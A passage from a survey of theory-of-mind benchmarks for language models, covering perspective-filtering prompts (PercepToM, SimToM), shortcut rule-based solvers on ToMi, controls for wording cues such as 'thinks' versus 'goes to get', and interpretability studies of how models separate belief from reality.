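When PercepToM used the models' own witness lists, GPT-4 Turbo still answered every false-belief question in ToMi correctly. GPT-4o's score on FANToM's false-belief sets rose from 1.7% to 56.6%, compared with 24.1% when it was told to think step by step. Llama-3 scored 74.4% on ToMi's false-belief questions with its own lists and 98.0% with the correct ones, so its mistakes about who perceived what lowered its score substantially.

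Sentence-by-sentence filtering also misses what a character learns when no sentence describes it. In the seven-line milk story, Sally returns to the kitchen after Anne has moved the milk. Sally witnesses her own return, but no later sentence mentions the milk, so it is still in the fridge in her filtered story. If the containers are transparent, the right answer is the pantry, because she can see the milk there. SymbolicToM, described earlier, handles this case.

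### The earlier two-step prompt

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, had already tried a simpler version of this idea, called SimToM, which has no witness labels. In one prompt, the model identifies the events a character knows about. In another, it answers the question given only those events. The name refers to simulation theory, the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position.

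With SimToM, GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions rose from 25.5% to 87.8%, compared with 74.3% when it was told to think step by step. On BigToM, GPT-3.5's false-belief score rose from 41.0% to 70.5%. When people filtered the stories instead of the model, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both benchmarks. Wilf and colleagues conclude that better perspective-taking could come close to solving these benchmarks. As with PercepToM, though, the model has little left to work out once the story is well filtered.

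SimToM's prompt for ToMi also states the observation rules that ToMi's stories assume. To check whether these rules accounted for the improvement, Wilf and colleagues added them to the ordinary prompts for GPT-3.5:

| Prompt | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 67.3% | 54.3% |
| Question with the rules | 71.5% | 48.3% |
| Step by step | 34.0% | 77.5% |
| Step by step with the rules | 78.8% | 48.0% |
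| SimToM | 81.0% | 51.0% |

They report that the rules made no difference, which is roughly true of overall accuracy. But when the model thought step by step, the rules raised its false-belief score by about 45 points and lowered its true-belief score by about 30. On these questions, step-by-step thinking with the rules did almost as well as SimToM. Most of SimToM's advantage over ordinary step-by-step thinking may therefore come from stating the rules, at least for this model.

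These results also compare performance on the same stories, with the same correct answers, with and without the rules, a comparison that the benchmarks with rule lists lacked. Stating the rules made GPT-3.5 more likely to give a false-belief answer whether or not the character had missed anything.

Separating SimToM's two steps did matter in another comparison. When a single prompt contained the rules and both steps, GPT-3.5 scored only 58.8% on ToMi's false-belief questions and 50.8% on BigToM's.

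The BigToM prompt leaves the model even less to work out, because it tells the model to check whether the story says that the character notices the change. If so, the model should keep the whole story, and if not, it should keep only the part before the change. Jung and colleagues object that such instructions are tailored to particular benchmarks. In their tests on ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 45.0% with SimToM and 91.5% with PercepToM, though Llama-3 did slightly better with SimToM.

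### Asking for every character's beliefs

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) also checks beliefs that a benchmark's questions don't cover. It has models list the facts of a story and then what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Its 895 stories come from an earlier benchmark, ToMBench, and cover hints, sarcasm and persuasion as well as false beliefs.

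In one story, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box on a terrace. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama-3.3 70B answered all six of ToMBench's questions about the story correctly, including where Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei will look. When it listed the characters' beliefs, it correctly left the move out of Zhang Wei's, but it wrongly wrote that Xiao Gang believes Zhang Wei knows about the move. The list came from a separate prompt, so it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers.

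Bawatneh and colleagues compared each model's list with a reference list. Their score, F1, combines the share of the model's items that match the reference with the share of reference items that the model found. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6% overall. It scored 78.5% on facts about the world, 52.9% on what a character believes about the world, and 54.9% on nested beliefs.

In a separate test, models received the reference list and labelled each belief in seven ways. One label, "knowledge access", concerns who shares the belief:

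- "Private" means that there is no evidence anyone else knows about the belief.
- "Shared" means that some of the characters know it in common.
- "Public" means that all of them do.

The ten models got between 56.1% and 74.6% of these labels right. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 50%. Access was the hardest of the seven labels for GPT-5 and both Gemini models. Mistral Small had the highest overall accuracy but recognised only 9.9% of the shared beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 78.2% of them, with an overall accuracy of 66.9%.

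These access labels differ from a witness set. A character's belief about an event can count as private if the character keeps it to themselves, even if everyone saw the event. A model could therefore correctly identify who saw Xiao Gang move the shirt and still choose the wrong label.

The label definitions may also need examples to be clear. On the 21 stories labelled by people, adding two worked examples and more detailed instructions raised Gemma-3 27B's accuracy across all seven labels from 81.5% to 92.9%. The main results come from prompts without examples. Three people labelled access in those 21 stories, and all three agreed 85.9% of the time.

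Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference beliefs and labels for the full benchmark. Its access labels had matched the human ones 89.2% of the time on the 21 stories, but nobody separately audited the finished set. GPT-5 judged which listed beliefs matched the reference. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama-3.3 as the judge instead, F1 scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. The gap between facts and beliefs is therefore more informative than the exact scores.

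### Knowledge a character could not plausibly have

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models track what characters have seen, without asking about knowledge or belief. In one story, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops next to someone who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model is then asked what Mark will do next.

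The choices are to look for Rufus or to call 911 for the injured person. Mark can't know about the injured person, so he should look for Rufus. The benchmark has 500 questions like this, about stories that average 93 words. GPT-5 adapted the stories from fiction posted online, and people checked and often revised them. Annotators also removed any explicit statement that the character lacks the knowledge, so readers must infer this from the situation.

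The same researchers wrote a harder task about plot holes. Its 1,000 stories average 601 words, and in half of them a character acts on information they could not have. A reader must decide whether the story makes sense and, if it doesn't, pick out the faulty passage. The results for four models and for people were:

| Who answered | Next action | Sound stories recognised | Flawed stories recognised | Plot holes overall |
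|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 93% | 27% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 88% | 48% | 68% |
| People | 92% | 82% | 70% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50% on the next-action questions and on plot-hole detection overall. Gemini 3 Pro flagged most of the flawed stories but also most of the sound ones. Longer reasoning hardly helped on the next-action questions, where GPT-5 scored 57% at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest.

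The human sample is small, as only two people answered 50 questions for each task. If the 92% means 46 correct answers out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. Even the low end is well above every model tested, though stronger models have since come out.

Telling the models to pay attention to what the characters know raised accuracy by an average of 14.8 points on the next-action questions and 12.6 points on plot holes. With this instruction, the best next-action score was 85%. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that models don't yet understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. The results better fit a narrower reading, that the models could often work out what a character knew but didn't do so without the instruction. SimpleToM found the same gap.

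Even that reading needs a control. The correct next action is always the one the character would take without the extra information, so a reminder about characters' knowledge may simply hint at which option to choose. A matching set of stories in which the character does find out, for example because Mark hears the injured person call for help, would show whether the reminder improves reasoning or just changes the preferred answer.

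The same problem affects an experiment on locating the plot holes. Yang and colleagues scored how much the words a model picked out overlapped with the faulty passage. GPT-5.4 scored 12% on the flawed stories. Highlighting the faulty event and the information that the character lacked raised this to 30%, and adding an instruction to check the character's knowledge raised it to 61%. People scored 61% without help and 86% with the highlighting. These figures exclude the stories without plot holes, so a model that had only become more likely to report a fault would also score higher.

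The pattern from 2024 holds only in part. Newer models still do better when a prompt directs them to a character's perspective, as Yang and colleagues' reminder did. RecToM's near-perfect scores on Hi-ToM also suggest this. Jung and colleagues' finding that models are good at perception inference is harder to extend. Their prompts stated who could see or hear what, so the models only had to apply a rule. In Yang and colleagues' stories, the models had to judge from the situation what a character could know, and most did poorly unless reminded to consider it. Neither 2026 study gave models correct witness labels for each event, so the finding that models often fail to use such labels still comes from 2024 models.

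## Whether explicit access gives the answer away

Both a reminder to consider what a character knows and a sentence about what the character saw may hint at the answer. In one BigToM story, a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk. A program could check the sentence about what Noor saw for the word "not", then answer "oat milk" if it found the word and "almond milk" if it didn't. It would be right about both the false-belief story and the true-belief control without using any information about Noor or what she believes. Stating explicitly what a character saw therefore makes wrong answers easier to interpret, but can leave it unclear whether a right answer came from reasoning about the character's beliefs.

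### A solver that ignores the characters

Le and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 with a short set of rules that answers every question in ToM-bAbI. The rules pick out one word in the question and then find a place in the story:

| Word in the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "beginning" | The first place mentioned for the object |
| "really" | The last place mentioned |
| "look" | The last place mentioned before the final "exited" |
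| "think" | The last place mentioned before the first "exited" |

If nobody exits after the sentence that first places the object, the rules for "look" and "think" simply give the last place mentioned.

In the seven-line milk story, Anne makes the final exit, and by then the milk is in the pantry, so the rules give "pantry" for where Sally will look. Sally makes the first exit, while the milk is still in the fridge, so the rules give "fridge" for where Anne thinks Sally will search. Both match the marked answers, although the rules never use either woman's name.

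The rules scored 100% on ToM-bAbI. Le and colleagues argue that a test of reasoning about other agents should at least be impossible to solve without information about those agents, and ToM-bAbI fails that requirement. The three neural networks they trained on its longer stories scored between 91% and 95%. The networks could have learned similar rules, but the scores alone don't show what they learned.

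On ToMi, the same rules answered 77.5% of questions correctly but got every question right for only 36.5% of stories. The lower figure is the joint accuracy:

joint accuracy = (1/|S|) × Σ_{s∈S} Π_{q∈Q(s)} c(q)

Here S is the set of stories, Q(s) is the set of questions about story s, and c(q) is 1 if the answer to question q is correct and 0 if it isn't. A single wrong answer makes the product for that story zero. If a system answers all six questions about one story correctly and five of the six about another, its average accuracy is 92% and its joint accuracy is 50%.

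ToMi's six questions cover where the object is, where it was at first, where each of the two main characters will look, and where each thinks the other will look. The rules don't use names, so they always predict that both characters will look in the same place. They therefore fail every story in which only one of the two knows where the object is, which is about a third of the dataset.

The networks' results on ToMi show why it also helps to score false-belief questions separately:

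| System | All questions | Stories fully correct | First-order false-belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 77.5% | 36.5% | not reported |
| Memory network | 77.2% | 44.3% | 12.6% |
| Relation network | 86.0% | 57.4% | 10.4% |
| Recurrent entity network | 90.6% | 66.8% | 55.0% |

The relation network passed more than half of the stories, but it nearly always answered incorrectly when a character was wrong about where the object was. Most of its joint score must have come from stories in which both characters knew the object's location. ToMi's faulty second-order labels also lowered the joint scores, but they don't explain the failures on first-order questions.

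Le and colleagues built several countermeasures into ToMi. ToM-bAbI had a separate generator for each type of story, and only true-belief stories lacked the word "exited", so its absence identified them. ToMi removes that clue by using a single generator whose true-belief stories can also contain departures. Distractor characters can leave too, as in one printed story where Aiden leaves a staircase before the text mentions a potato. Taken literally, the rule for "think" gives no answer there, because the story doesn't place the potato anywhere before the first "exited".

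A more elaborate set of rules could still solve ToMi, but Le and colleagues point out that the rules would have to take the characters into account. Such rules would then track beliefs much as the generator's own belief record does.

Another countermeasure is to use matched true-belief and false-belief stories, but the program that checks Noor's story for "not" would still answer both versions correctly, because that word is the difference between them.

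### Missing something that doesn't matter

A designer can catch that program by having the character miss something in every version of the story. Suppose Leah and Omar are in a studio:

1. Leah puts the scissors in a drawer and shuts it.
2. Omar moves the scissors to a tin and puts the lid on. Leah sees him do this.
3. Omar waters the plant. Leah does not see him do this.

Leah thinks the scissors are in the tin, but a solver that treats "does not see" as a sign of a false belief will answer "drawer".

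Changing which event Leah misses, and which event comes last, gives four versions. The table compares the right answers with those of two shortcuts:

| Order of events | Right answer | Shortcut: any "does not see" means the drawer | Shortcut: only the last sentence about seeing counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leah sees the scissors moved, then misses the watering | tin | drawer | drawer |
| Leah misses the scissors being moved, then sees the watering | drawer | drawer | tin |
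| Leah misses the watering, then sees the scissors moved | tin | drawer | tin |
| Leah sees the watering, then misses the scissors being moved | drawer | drawer | drawer |

Each shortcut gets two of the four right, and so does always naming the same container. To get all four right, a solver has to connect what Leah saw or missed with the event that moved the scissors.

The model could still do this without considering that the person was Leah, for example by checking which event comes just before "does not see". Adding Hana, who sees whatever Leah misses and misses whatever Leah sees, would detect this shortcut too, because the correct answers for the two women would then differ within the same story. A control question about whether Leah saw the scissors being moved would help explain any failure.

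### Changing whether the character sees the move

Sean Trott and colleagues published a set of stories in 2023 that researchers have since used to compare many models. Jones, Trott and Bergen describe its 12 scenarios, each with 16 versions, in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. In the true-belief versions, David is there when she moves it. The versions also vary which place is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether the final sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" or describes him going to get it. Because each place is mentioned twice and the order varies, a model can't reliably answer by choosing the place mentioned most often or most recently.

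However, the battery doesn't remove every useful word. In a scenario about keys, Ed watches Seana move them in the true-belief version, while the false-belief version states that he "doesn't see" her do it. The program that checks for "not" would still succeed in at least that scenario.

The human baseline comes from online workers who each completed the last sentence of one story. Jones and colleagues excluded 543 of the 1,156 people, nearly all because they had failed to say correctly where the object was at the start and end. The remaining 613 answered 82.7% correctly. The comparison favours people, because only they were screened for knowing both locations.

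Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with downloadable weights. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the object's old and new locations as the next word. For 14 of the models, the answers shifted reliably depending on whether the character had seen the object move. The best model scored 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Scores rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size.

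The sample included no closed frontier models, so the scores don't show what the best systems of late 2026 can do. They do show that making clear who saw what doesn't make a story easy for every language model. Many of these models failed to use the difference between the versions at all, either as a clue about belief or as a word pattern.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models chose the old location more often when the final sentence used "thinks" than when it described the character going to get the object. One possible reason is that English speakers tend to say "John knows" when they accept that John is right, so "John thinks" can suggest that he's wrong.

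Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, examined this effect in 17 models using the same battery. The results for OLMo 2, whose developers also publish its training data, are especially clear. These are for three sizes of the model, in billions of parameters, before any training to follow instructions:

| Size | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
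|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With "thinks" in the last sentence, the 13B model named the old location in 94% of false-belief stories and 81% of true-belief stories. Its answers therefore depended only slightly on whether the character had seen the move. Testing it only on false-belief stories with "thinks" would have suggested that it had almost mastered the task.

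To check whether the verb itself was responsible, Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared a 7B model's internal activations for matching "thinks" and "goes to get" versions. They averaged the difference over 11 scenarios and added it to the activations for the twelfth. In stories that ended with the character going to get the object, this raised accuracy when the character had a false belief and lowered it when the belief was true. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effects. Adding the difference evidently pushes the model towards the old location, whatever the character saw.

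Instruction training reduced the effect of the verb somewhat, while reasoning training increased it. The verb could interfere with real reasoning about beliefs, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind. Still, a correct answer to a false-belief question containing "think" is weak evidence of theory of mind unless the model also passes the true-belief control with the same verb.

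### High scores without written reasoning

Training can also teach a model how a benchmark works. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions. About two-thirds were Hi-ToM-style questions up to the third order, and the rest came from ExploreToM. They used either reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers in a format that included written reasoning, or ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone.

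The table shows accuracy on fourth-order questions, which neither method used in training, and on ToMi, a separate benchmark:

| Model | Fourth order | ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen 0.5B, before training | 24% | 29% |
| Qwen 0.5B, reinforcement learning | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen 0.5B, fine-tuned on answers | 88% | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, before training | 29% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B, reinforcement learning | 83% | 74% |
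| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned on answers | 94% | 81% |

Fine-tuning on answers did at least as well as reinforcement learning in all four comparisons, although it never trained the models to write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning led smaller models to write less. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%, and the smallest models often just repeated the answer. A 7B model with a longer context window kept writing coherent explanations. When Lu and colleagues gave these explanations to GPT-4o-mini with the conclusions removed, its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 31% to 77%.

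Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without simulating mental states step by step, which is the ability the benchmarks were meant to test. They suggest that the smaller models rely on regularities in the data, and mention that "yes" is the right answer to 22% of ExploreToM's questions while "no" is right for only 4%. Their own models can't have learned from that imbalance, because the training set had no yes-or-no questions.

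The experiment is good evidence that a high score doesn't require written reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the models didn't track beliefs, because a model can track them internally. The models' success on fourth-order questions is also less impressive than it seems, since most such questions in Hi-ToM need fewer than four layers of belief. But the skill seems narrow. Fine-tuning on the answers reduced the models' scores on a standard mathematics test almost to zero. If a model has trained on thousands of stories from one generator, a correct answer about another story from that generator is weak evidence of how it would handle a story from elsewhere.

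### Parsing, tracking and belief

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a different criticism, which applies even to models that have never trained on a benchmark. It argues that most of the benchmarks' difficulty comes from reading events correctly and keeping track of their effects, and very little from reasoning about belief.

Their method, PDDL-MIND, uses a formal language developed for automated planning. A language model translates the story into a list of actions such as "move", "open" and "tell". A program then carries out each action if its requirements hold, for example that a person can only grab something within reach, and records the resulting state. Finally, the language model answers the question from this record. These are GPT-4o's scores on two benchmarks set in homes:

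| What GPT-4o received | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, with an instruction to reason step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| A list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The program's checked record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

On FANToM, the checked record raised accuracy from 74.7% to 80.0%. Yi and colleagues compare this with the human score of 87.5%, but the human score is an "All" score, which isn't comparable with an average over single questions.

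The results support the claim that GPT-4o had trouble following events. But the program's record also includes what each person has seen and heard, so the program has already worked out who perceived what. Yi and colleagues count this as tracking, though it is arguably a large part of theory of mind. Their results are equally consistent with GPT-4o having struggled to infer who had seen or heard what.

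Much of the improvement was also on questions about people's goals. In MMToM-QA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on goal questions but only from 85.3% to 91.0% on belief questions. In MuMA-ToM, however, accuracy on belief questions rose by 31 percentage points.

Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining mistakes and attributed 13 to a faulty record and 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct one. In one of the 27, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o had a correct record of what she saw but misjudged what she wanted, concluding that she was looking for chips.

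For the Sally-Anne test, they go further and claim that a solver can recover almost the whole procedure from the words alone. "Mary moves the ball to the basket" names the person, the object and the destination. A model that answers such an explicit story correctly can turn sentences into events and update a record, but it may not be able to judge what someone would notice in an unfamiliar situation.

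### What happens inside the models

Experiments on models' internals can test whether an answer depends on what the character saw. Prakash and colleagues found in their lookback study that a sentence about access can change which information a model retrieves. Two studies from 2026 examine how a model then chooses between a belief and the facts.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used stories only a few sentences long. In one kind, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. As in the stories about Leah, every item includes something the character saw and something she missed. The order of the two events varies at random, so a solver that always repeats the last colour would be right only half the time.

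That precaution mattered for the smallest models. Qwen2.5-3B answered 87% of these items correctly, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter whom Carol saw went first or last. Three 7B models did well in either order. When the researchers changed whom Carol saw, the answer switched to the other colour in about 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that these models used the sentence about whom Carol saw to pick the right event, at least in very simple stories.

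When the text stated a character's belief outright, answers no longer depended on what the character could see. If a story said "Anna believes the cup is blue", adding a sentence about what she could see left the answer unchanged at least 95% of the time. Such a story tests whether the model can retrieve a stated belief, which is easier than working one out from what a character saw.

Steele and colleagues then looked for the place where a model separates belief from reality. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and copied small parts of the internal numbers from one run to another. They found two mechanisms:

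- A **value slot** holds the colour. Changing it altered answers about reality nearly as much as answers about belief.
- A **router**, active where the question ends, selects whether the model reports the belief or the fact. Copying it from a story about a different object and colour made the model switch between belief and reality within the original story. The other story's colour never appeared in the answer.

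Removing the part of OLMo-2-7B that selects the belief reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. So these models had a separate mechanism for choosing whose version to report, and didn't answer belief questions just by repeating the most prominent colour.

The evidence comes from a small set of templates and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Steele and colleagues didn't locate the step where a model works out a belief from what a character saw, although they showed that the answer depends on it.

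In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked whether such mechanisms are specific to reasoning about minds by comparing false beliefs with false photographs, which Deborah Zaitchik had used with preschoolers in 1990. If someone photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue and the owner then drives it to Juniper Lane, the photograph still shows Elm Avenue. Like Sally's belief, the photograph is out of date, but it isn't a mental state.

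They added a comparison from Python. Later changes to the list `a` also change `b` if `b` is another name for `a`, but not if `b` is a copy. Asking for an item in `b` is therefore like asking about a belief or a photograph that may be out of date.

The researchers measured how much each attention head, a component that carries information from one part of the text to another, affected the answer. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of heads responded to whether a belief, photograph or list had fallen out of date, and a mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects for detecting outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with that for photographs and at 0.87 with that for code.

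To test whether the signal was really shared, they calculated how 22 heads' outputs differed between outdated and current items. They then added the difference from one task to the same heads during another, and measured how far it pushed the model towards the other answer. The table gives the effect as a percentage of what the task's own signal achieved:

| Task tested | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
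|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal taken from photographs changed the model's answers about belief as strongly as one taken from beliefs. The transfer was much weaker in some other cases, so the model processes the three tasks in only partly the same way.

This counts against the idea that the models only memorised the wording of Sally-Anne stories, because the Python items contain no story. It also means that a correct answer doesn't show that a model has machinery specifically for reasoning about minds, though Sahin and colleagues say they haven't ruled such machinery out. They used three story templates and two models, and every question was first-order.

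Their belief stories also make access explicit. In one story, Alice drives on and "is unable to see the truck", while in the control version she sees the owner move it. The study therefore shows what a model does when told what Alice can see, but not how well it would infer from a description of streets and buildings that she couldn't see the truck.

Adding photograph stories to behavioural tests would be useful for the same reason. A model that fails both the photograph and the belief questions probably has trouble with outdated information in general. A model that fails only the belief questions may have trouble working out what the character saw. The photograph story doesn't require that step, because the text states when someone took the picture.

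### Testing one inference at a time

Designers who state access explicitly can reply that they want to test whether a model can work out what someone believes from what that person saw. If the story left access unclear, the answer would also depend on the reader's guesses about whether doors or packaging blocked someone's view. Designers can test whether a model infers access in a separate task, as Percept-ToMi does by asking who perceived what each sentence describes.

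That is sound test design. Yi and colleagues similarly hold the record of events fixed and examine the remaining mistakes.

The reply also answers part of the criticism that these stories need only a simple procedure. Someone who applies the rule that people believe what they last saw to the right person and event has made the inference the story is meant to test. It doesn't matter that a short program could do the same, or that the model uses the same heads for photographs. The serious objection is that some solvers ignore the person or the event, such as the "exited" rules and the program that looks for "not". Stories like the four about Leah, with a second character added, can expose those solvers while keeping access just as clear.

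However, testing the steps separately can't show that a model will combine them, and in SimpleToM, models often didn't. To test whether a model will use what it can infer about access, designers also need stories that leave the inference to the model and ask only what the character will do.
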